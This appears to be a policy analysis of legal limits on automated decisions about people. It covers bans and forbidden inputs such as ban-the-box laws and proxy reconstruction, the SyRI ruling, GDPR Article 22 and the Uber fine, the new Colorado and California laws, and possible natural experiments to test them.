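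A forbidden use is a purpose nobody may use a system for, whatever its inputs. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned several uses since February 2025. Harneys' *The EU AI Act* (2025) lists these as including social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except, in the case of emotions, for medical or safety reasons. An employer cannot make an emotion-reading tool lawful by having a manager check its output.

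A required result is a limit on the errors a system may make, or on the gap it may leave between groups. Under the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, an American federal agency fails to comply if it reports an improper payment rate of 10 per cent or more for a programme. The limit applies whether a person or a computer approved the payments. An agency can choose how to meet such a limit, but the limit's effect depends on which errors count. If only wrongful payments count, an agency can improve its figures by refusing doubtful claims, which was Mashaw's worry about quality control.

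Whether these limits apply can still be disputed. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. Human involvement can determine whether a ban applies. Article 5 forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, but it exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

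### Hiding criminal records from employers

Ban-the-box laws provide some of the best causal evidence on forbidden inputs. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with criminal records find work. Because black men are more likely to have a record, supporters also expected the laws to narrow the racial gap in employment.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They randomly varied each man's apparent race, black or white, and whether he had a record. Employers that asked about records called white applicants slightly more often than otherwise identical black ones. After the laws took effect, that gap became more than four times as large,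 according to the University of Michigan's *‘ban the box’ laws may increase employment discrimination*.

The probable reason is statistical discrimination. An employer who can't see whether a man has a record may guess from his race. Black men without records are then worse off, because they can no longer show on the form that the guess is wrong.

Doleac and Hansen studied employment instead of callbacks, using differences in when and how states and cities adopted the laws. *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, their working paper, estimates that the laws reduced the probability of having a job by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled black men and by 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men. For the black men, this was a fall of about 5 per cent from an employment rate of roughly 67 per cent.

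The studies' agreement is more convincing because they have different weaknesses. The callback study did not measure hiring, but its applications varied at random, so nothing else on them could explain the racial gap. Doleac and Hansen measured employment, but they had to assume that without the new laws, employment in the places that adopted them would have changed as it did elsewhere.

Other researchers disagree. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study: ‘Ban the Box’ Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, Shoag and Veuger concluded that the laws help low-skilled African American workers and probably harm women, who are less likely to have convictions. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, has also criticised the unfavourable studies. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* mentions that critique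 but describes an apparent consensus that the laws help people with records while encouraging racial stereotyping.

Agan and Starr call the policy counterproductive for reducing racial disparities "at least taken alone", but they don't conclude that every such law should be repealed. They suggest combining the policy with stronger enforcement against discrimination or tax credits for employers who hire people with records.

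All of these studies concern human employers. A recruiter who sees a name can form a stereotype from it. An organisation can keep names out of a model altogether, but the model may still receive other facts that reveal much the same information.

### How a removed input can come back

Suppose a lender trains a model on its staff's past decisions. The staff approved 60 per cent of 1,000 applicants from group A and 40 per cent of 1,000 from group B, although both groups were equally likely to repay. The lender deletes group membership from the data but keeps the neighbourhood, and 80 per cent of group A live in the north of the city, compared with 20 per cent of group B.

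The northern applicants therefore include 800 people from group A, of whom staff approved 480, and 200 from group B, of whom they approved 80. In total, staff approved 560 of the 1,000 northern applicants, and they approved 440 applicants in the south. The model has no information about applicants' groups, and it gives every northerner a score of 56 and every southerner a score of 44.

Suppose the model also sees which kind of school each applicant attended, and that school type matches the group as often as address does. Of the people with both the northern address and the school typical of group A, 94 per cent belong to group A. The table assumes that address and school are unrelated within each group.

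| What the model sees | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group | 60.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Neighbourhood | 53.6 | 46.4 | 7.2 |
| Neighbourhood and school | 55.3 | 44.7 | 10.6 |
| None of these | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Removing group membership from the inputs reduces the gap, but each correlated fact restores part of it. The effect on decisions can be larger than the effect on scores. If the lender sees only the neighbourhood and approves everyone who scores above 50, it approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. With group membership included, it would have approved everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The ban therefore reduces the gap from 100 points to 60, which is still three times the gap in the staff's own decisions.

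The lender could delete the address and school as well. But real records contain many such traces, and some of them also help predict who will repay.

This may explain why removing gender and nationality worked in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The remaining facts there presumably revealed little about gender, whereas in Barach's simulation they differed a lot between men and women.

The hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited was racially biased even though it did not use race, so a ban on using race would have changed nothing. The researchers needed records of patients' race to find the bias. A law that forbids using race in a decision should therefore let auditors use it to check the results.

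Including race can even help the disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) used college admissions data to show that a model with access to race could improve both the academic performance of the students chosen and the number of Black students among them. One reason is that the same test score can predict different results for students from different groups, and a model without race has to interpret the score the same way for everyone. The finding applies to a college that uses the predictions to admit more Black students. A college without that aim could use the same information to exclude them. The U.S. Supreme Court has since restricted the use of race in admissions.

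The company survey showed that people strongly disapprove of programs that use race, but whether removing race makes decisions fairer depends on what the model predicts, which other facts it receives and what the organisation does with the score.

### The SyRI ruling

The best-known court ruling against an automated welfare system concerned SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI linked records from several public bodies, and the law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. A risk model gave points for certain indicators and flagged people who scored above a cut-off as potential hits. Analysts checked these for false positives before the ministry issued a risk report, which it could keep for two years.

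The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court. It had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a risk report about them. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it used.

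The court ruled against the system even though analysts checked its output. It found this check insufficient because the public could not see how the analysts made the final selection, and the people concerned did not learn this either. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the check protected anyone.

However, the ruling does not ban predicting fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud could justify linking records, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. It also left in force the section of the law that lets agencies share data. It objected to the combination of extensive data, secrecy and weak safeguards, so a narrower law with more disclosure and an independent review might have survived. The case therefore supports notice and outside scrutiny at least as much as it supports forbidding the use.

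The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, which makes it harder to say what the ruling changed. The judgment also contains no estimate of how many people SyRI wrongly flagged, so it can't show how many errors ended with the system.

### What replaces a withdrawn system

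The replacement for a withdrawn system also makes errors, as happened with Flint's water pipes. Digging in the wrong place does less harm, though, than wrongly accusing a claimant.

Oregon withdrew a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate, after critics published concerns about racial bias in a similar tool in Allegheny County. Oregon's staff still had to choose which reports to investigate. Judging the withdrawal would require comparing how often staff investigated families unnecessarily or missed abuse before and after the change, for similar reports. Evidence of bias in Allegheny's tool is a reason to worry about Oregon's, but it doesn't show that Oregon's staff make better decisions without the tool.

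A ban may also fail to stop the use. On 2 December 2026, Article 5 began to prohibit AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. National authorities are responsible for enforcing this ban along with the rest of Article 5, although it does not concern decisions about individuals. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed a regulator 15 months after the deadline for doing so.

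First-day figures are a poor guide to the long run, especially when fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the missing regulators are a problem for the older bans too, because social scoring and emotion recognition at work are harder to spot than a public website, so someone has to inspect the systems.

### The argument of *Against Predictive Optimization*

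Some people think that better safeguards cannot rescue certain systems. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make this case against systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Their examples include scores for reoffending, job performance and creditworthiness. Software that applies a written eligibility rule is outside their argument. It runs roughly as follows:

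1. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the public has accepted them on that basis.
2. A system that exercises power over people must at least keep those promises to be legitimate.
3. Seven flaws, which arise from the ordinary steps of building and using such a system, undermine the promises.
4. Technical changes cannot remove the flaws without giving up what made the approach attractive.
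5. Eight important systems show evidence of all seven flaws, so new systems will probably have them too.
6. Such systems should therefore count as illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise.

Most of the argument depends on the third premise. The seven flaws are:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't help.
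- The measured outcome may differ from the one that matters. Courts want to know about future crimes, but the data record arrests.
- The training data may not represent the people being scored. A lender knows how borrowers repaid, but not how rejected applicants would have done.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict, with or without machine learning.
- When groups have different rates of the predicted outcome, a well-calibrated score cannot also give them equal rates of false alarms.
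- A proper chance to contest decisions costs staff time, which uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score, and those who know how it works benefit most.

An organisation that provides proper human oversight and appeals loses much of the efficiency that justified the automated system. If it skimps on them, people cannot correct the system's mistakes. When a system predicts the wrong thing, even a careful reviewer can correct the result only by making the decision again from the beginning.

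The fifth premise is weaker than it looks. The 2023 draft covers eight systems and seven possible flaws, and the evidence was only partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for a life-insurance tool. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues plausibly attribute many of these gaps to secretive companies and a lack of research, but missing information about a tool is not evidence that it fails. They also chose the eight systems from a list of 47 for their importance and available documentation, so controversial systems may be overrepresented.

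The conclusion also stops short of a permanent ban. Developers can overcome the presumption that a system is illegitimate by answering 27 questions about the seven flaws, and the draft accepts that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. The draft's abstract calls these systems "presumptively illegitimate", whereas the abstract of the 2024 published version says the approach fails "on its own terms". Green would also require agencies to justify a system in advance, but his "red lines" rule out some uses completely.

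### Would officials do better?

One objection to a ban is that officials have many of the same flaws as models. A judge deciding bail also relies on arrest records and cannot know what the defendant will do. Researchers have compared statistical predictions with professional judgement since the 1950s. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which found statistical methods about 13 per cent more accurate than clinicians. If a well-tested model makes fewer mistakes than the officials who would replace it, refusing to use it harms people.

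Wang, Kapoor and colleagues recognise the appeal of this argument and concede that human judgement can be inconsistent, costly and biased. They reply partly by questioning how accurate the models are. They cite research in which COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a simple two-input model nearly matched it. The developer of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, but an independent study found 0.63.

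These examples support independent testing more than they support a ban. Untrained people can match COMPAS, but that doesn't show that judges do better than it. The objection covers only well-tested tools, and the sepsis tool was not well tested.

The reply's more important point is that accurate predictions may still produce bad decisions. In a study the draft discusses, economists proposed using predicted deaths to decide who should get hip and knee replacements. Withholding surgery from the riskiest 10 per cent would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would soon die, but it would delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Wrong predictions would account for about 79 per cent of those turned away.

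Defenders can answer that someone has to wait when operations are scarce, and that the patients who get them instead may benefit more. But the model predicts death rather than benefit, so its accuracy cannot show whether they do. A trial would have to compare patients' outcomes under each way of choosing who gets an operation.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also suggest simple formulas, broad priority categories and lotteries among qualified applicants, which a government could use instead of a complex model or an unaided official. They point to the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, where officials used categories such as age and occupation. People could understand the rules, argue about them and plan ahead. Categories can be crude and favour well-organised groups, so these alternatives need testing too.

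The objection therefore holds against a blanket ban, but only for systems that someone has tested against realistic alternatives, using the outcome that matters. It is not enough for a model to predict its own target well. The burden of proof stays roughly where the draft puts it, with the organisation that wants to use the system.

### Why limits are hard to rank beside oversight

Human oversight changes how an organisation decides a set of cases, while a ban can change which cases it decides, so their effects are seldom measured on the same people.

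Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud system flags 1,000 of a city's 50,000 benefit claimants, and 700 of them are innocent. Reviewers clear 280 of the innocent people and 30 who committed fraud. If the city instead bans the system and relies on tip-offs, it investigates 500 people, 300 of them innocent.

| Arrangement | People investigated | Innocent | Frauds found | Innocent share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
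| System alone | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| System with reviewers | 690 | 420 | 270 | 61% |
| Ban, with tip-offs instead | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |

Oversight and the ban produce almost the same share of mistaken investigations. But the ban spares 120 more innocent people and misses 70 more frauds. It also exposes different people to investigation, since neighbours may report someone the system would never have flagged. A study of reviewers would measure the results in the second row but not those in the third.

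A fair comparison would count what happens to all 50,000 claimants. The city could randomly assign some districts to the system with reviewers, some to a version without certain inputs, and others to tip-offs alone. Independent investigators would then examine a random sample of claimants in every district, including people nobody had flagged. The study would also have to run long enough to detect changes in who claims, because some eligible people may stay away from a benefit office that searches their records.

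## Which safeguards recent laws choose and exchange

Legislators have had to choose between safeguards without a comparison of this kind. A law that lets a company offer an appeal instead of another protection suggests that legislators considered the appeal an acceptable replacement. But they may also have been responding to costs, lobbying or a lawsuit, so the text of a law can't show whether the replacement works.

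### Article 22 and the fine on Uber

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

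Article 22 of the GDPR accepts either human oversight or, in limited circumstances, an appeal. A decision is not solely automated if a person takes a real part in it before it takes effect. When a computer decides alone under the contract or consent exception, a person must be available to reconsider the decision.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated on the case and describes the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber suspended drivers' accounts when its software suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently deactivated them when customers gave the drivers low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber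 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

Uber has appealed. It says that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) and that the authority examined policies Uber had discontinued years ago (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). Even if both statements are true of Uber today, they may not answer the findings, which concern 2018 to 2022.

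The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. The fine shows how seriously the authority takes human review, but not how many suspensions such review would have prevented. The authority has not published how many drivers lost their accounts or how many of them had done nothing wrong.

Regulators may also find it easier to prove that nobody reviewed a decision than to prove that a reviewer was careless. People are unlikely to use a right to human intervention if they do not know they have it, and PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority also surveyed the public and found that nearly two in five residents did not know.

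The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now also rely on their own "legitimate interests" to justify an automated decision, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains. They must still tell people about the automation and let them contest the decision, including through human review. Parliament relaxed a limit on when a computer may decide alone and relied on notice and appeals to protect people afterwards. Decisions based on particularly sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted. The law firm cautions that the process Uber was fined for would not necessarily have been lawful in the UK.

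The EU may also relax Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. It would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automating decisions, and clarify that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The change was still a proposal when PPC Land reported on the fine in August 2026. The omnibus regulation that did become law in 2026 amended the AI Act.

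That regulation also postponed the AI Act's human oversight duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties will apply to most such uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

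Under the AI Act, organisations cannot substitute human oversight for their other duties. Providers must also manage risks and test accuracy, and public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Colorado, by contrast, has kept human review but abandoned impact assessments.

### What Colorado dropped

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public services. The table compares the main duties of organisations that use automated systems.

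| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Carry out impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Tell people that a system will play a part | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the system's role after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
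| Offer human review after an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado's earlier act already required both impact assessments and human review, so the state did not add human review to make up for dropping the assessments. The new law removed the duties that concerned whole systems and kept those that an individual can use. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses had criticised the earlier duties as too broad.

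The remaining rights help with some errors much more than others. A tenant whose record contains somebody else's eviction can have it corrected and ask a person to review the decision. But the right to correction does not cover predictions or scores, and the remaining rights are little help when a system consistently underrates one group, as the American hospital score did. A careful impact assessment could have revealed that pattern. Discrimination remains illegal under other Colorado laws, but a person needs evidence to bring a case, and the act no longer requires companies to look for it.

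The act also has large exemptions. It excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so a fraud model like DWP's would probably fall outside it. People can't sue under the act itself, and the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

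Enforcement may start late. The company x.AI has challenged the law in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and the federal government joined the litigation over the original act in April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce that act over the summer.

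A court order of 27 April also protects companies under the new act. According to The Legal 500, x.AI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. The state had scheduled a public hearing on the rules for 26 October, so this period will probably extend into 2027. The order does not invalidate the act, and companies will still have to comply from 1 January.

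### An appeal instead of an opt-out in California

California's privacy rules on automated decisions more explicitly let businesses exchange one safeguard for another. Consumers can generally opt out of having a system make a significant decision about them, but according to The Legal 500, a business can avoid some opt-out duties by offering a qualifying human appeal. The rules apply to existing systems from 1 January 2027.

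An appeal is probably a better safeguard against errors than an opt-out, because people can see the result before deciding whether to appeal. To opt out, they have to guess in advance that the system will treat them badly. A nurse who spent six years caring for a parent might suspect that hiring software will misread the gap in her career, but few applicants know enough about the software to make such a guess.

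However, an appeal comes after the refusal, when the job may already have gone to someone else. It also doesn't help people who object to being judged by automated means. These rules let the business decide which safeguard to offer, so a person who would rather opt out may only be able to appeal.

### Corroboration without new information

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on a system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer cannot use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text.

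The bill follows a broader one that Newsom vetoed in 2025, criticising its notice requirements and its limit on the use of customer ratings. According to a June 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947* (2026), the legislature left out that limit and notice before use, and added the ban on output that a reviewer cannot corroborate. In effect, legislators gave up a substantive limit on an input and relied more on human oversight.

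They then weakened the oversight. The June version of the bill required the reviewer to investigate independently, but the final version lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a waiter because customers gave him low ratings. A reviewer could corroborate the recommendation by rereading the ratings, without learning that customers were complaining about a slow kitchen. The law allows the reviewer to talk to witnesses or read the waiter's personnel file, but does not require it.

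Outside information seems to have helped the child-welfare staff notice wrong scores, and the June version would have given California's reviewers more such information. It would also have covered independent contractors and banned employers from predicting workers' behaviour to make employment decisions about them. The final text drops that general ban and covers only employees. Uber, which opposed the June version, would therefore not have to corroborate the suspension of a driver who is legally a contractor.

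The employer must tell the employee that a system was the main basis for the decision and that a person corroborated it, but enforcement is limited. The penalty is $500 per violation, and according to an article in The National Law Review, dismissed employees cannot use the law to recover lost wages.

### When adding a reviewer takes a decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions that rest solely on automation, and California's privacy rules focus on systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. An organisation can avoid these rules by involving a person in the decision, as employers can under New York's Local Law 144. Those affected may then lose the right to contest the decision under the GDPR or California's rules.

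This can make a poor review attractive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer refuses 100,000 claims a year. If its system decides alone, 10 per cent of the claimants appeal and staff spend 30 minutes on each appeal, or 5,000 hours in total. If staff instead spend one minute approving each refusal, they need only 1,667 hours. The insurer saves time by calling the result a human decision, even if the staff catch almost no errors.

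More generally, let *a* be the time an appeal takes, *m* the time a review takes and *t*, as before, the take-up rate. Reviewing every refusal is cheaper than hearing appeals if

*m* < *ta*.

In this example, the limit is 3 minutes. If the law counts only reviews that take at least 10 minutes, reviewing every file would take 16,667 hours, and the insurer would do better to offer appeals. A strict definition of human involvement therefore removes the saving, though it may also discourage careful reviews that organisations would otherwise provide. The calculation leaves out the cost of paying claims after successful appeals, which is another reason for the insurer to prefer a review that changes nothing.

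Courts and regulators have responded by looking at what the person contributes to the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having an employee who just follows the score therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The test in UK law is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and someone who only approves the output is also unlikely to meet it.

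The next table compares five descriptions of what a person must do, and what an organisation gains by meeting each one. The Dutch description comes from draft guidance the authority published in 2025.

| Rule | What the person must have or do | What the organisation gains |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch draft guidance on the GDPR | Real authority to overrule the system, and the willingness to use it when necessary | The decision is not solely automated |
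| California's privacy rules | Understand and evaluate the output, consider relevant information and be able to change the decision | The system does not replace human decision-making |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Have training and authority, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors and not default to the output | It has provided the review it owes after an unfavourable decision |
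| California's SB 947 | Corroborate the decision with the system's own data or other relevant information | It may use the output to discipline or dismiss |
| EU AI Act | Have competence, training and authority, and be able to override or stop the system | It has met one of several duties |

Colorado's act has the most demanding description of an individual review, but requires one only if someone asks for it and it is commercially reasonable. Companies also have much less to gain by adding a reviewer beforehand, because the act covers a decision whenever the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, even if a person has the final say. A company can avoid the act by using a tool that only organises or summarises information, without producing a score or recommendation that influences the decision.

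SB 947 falls between these approaches. The duty to corroborate applies only if the employer relied primarily on the system. Another article in The National Law Review notes that the law does not define "primarily relies". An employer could say that the manager's opinion came first and the score second. The law partly guards against this by reversing the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it either did not primarily rely on the system or followed the rules.

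These descriptions usefully cover the reviewer's knowledge, powers and conduct, but none requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Even Colorado's requirement not to default to the system's output is hard to check from ordinary records. A reviewer who overturns one of 100 refusals has done well if it was the only wrong one, but badly if 20 were wrong. A minimum overruling rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions. Regulators need cases with known errors or an independent re-examination of the files to tell careful agreement from habit.

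### What researchers could learn from the new laws

Several of the new laws start on fixed dates and apply in only some places, so researchers could compare people a law affects with similar people it does not. Such natural experiments, which rely on a change the researchers did not control, could provide better evidence than the laws' texts do.

| Change | Start | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
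|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | One company's decisions in Colorado and in nearby states | Notice, correction and review all start together |
| California's privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Businesses that offer an opt-out and those that offer an appeal | Businesses choose which to offer |
| California's SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | One employer's staff in California and elsewhere | Employers may change how they describe their reliance on the system |
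| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | One company's use of the same system in the EU and the UK | Oversight starts alongside other duties |
| UK's 2025 act | Already in effect | One company's decisions in the UK and the EU | Researchers must rely on old records for the period before |

SB 947 is the most promising test of human oversight, because corroboration is its central requirement and large employers often use the same software in several states. Researchers have until the end of June 2027 to record what happens without that requirement.

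Evaluators would need the system's output and the final decision in each case, including cases where the system recommended dismissal and a manager refused. They would also need to know what information the manager saw, how long the review took, and whether the employee complained or won the job back. Employers should record their reliance on the system in the same way before and after the law starts. Otherwise, a fall in decisions that "primarily" rely on it could reflect only a change in how employers classify them.

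These records would show whether managers overrule the system more often, but not whether they are right to do so. Finding that out requires an independent re-examination of a random sample of cases, as it does for an insurer's refusals. Here, the investigators who re-examine the cases must not know when or where each one occurred.

Suppose the investigators find that wrongful dismissals in California fall from 12 to 8 per cent, while elsewhere they fall from 11 to 10. Subtracting the change elsewhere gives an estimated reduction of 3 percentage points. With 1,000 dismissals from each place and period, the 95 per cent interval would run from a reduction of 6.8 points to an increase of 0.8. With 4,000 from each, it would run from a reduction of 4.9 points to one of 1.1. For a useful study, the investigators would therefore have to examine about 16,000 files or find a setting where errors are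 more common. Like Doleac and Hansen's study, theirs would also depend on the places being comparable, which is easier to check with several years of records.

Colorado's start date leaves much less time. The act requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision, but only for decisions from 2027 onwards. Any company willing to take part in a study would need to keep records of its 2026 decisions now, along with its figures on complaints and reversals. The attorney general's annual reports, which begin in January 2028, will include the number of enforcement actions and of chances given to companies to correct violations, but not how many people asked for a review or won one.

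The court order could help researchers separate the effect of the duties from the effect of enforcement. Companies must comply from January, but the attorney general will be able to pursue only violations that occur after the order's protection ends. If many more companies start offering reviews then, enforcement probably matters. The comparison would be weaker if companies prepare early or the court blocks the act.

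Colorado's rules also allow a randomized experiment, since a company may do more than the act requires. The company could offer every refused applicant a human review on request and, for a randomly chosen half of all applicants, also have a person check any refusal before it takes effect. Comparing the errors left in the two groups would show how much human oversight adds to an appeal. A prominent public notice is enough under the act, so the company could also send individual notices to a random group of applicants and measure how much more often they ask for a review.
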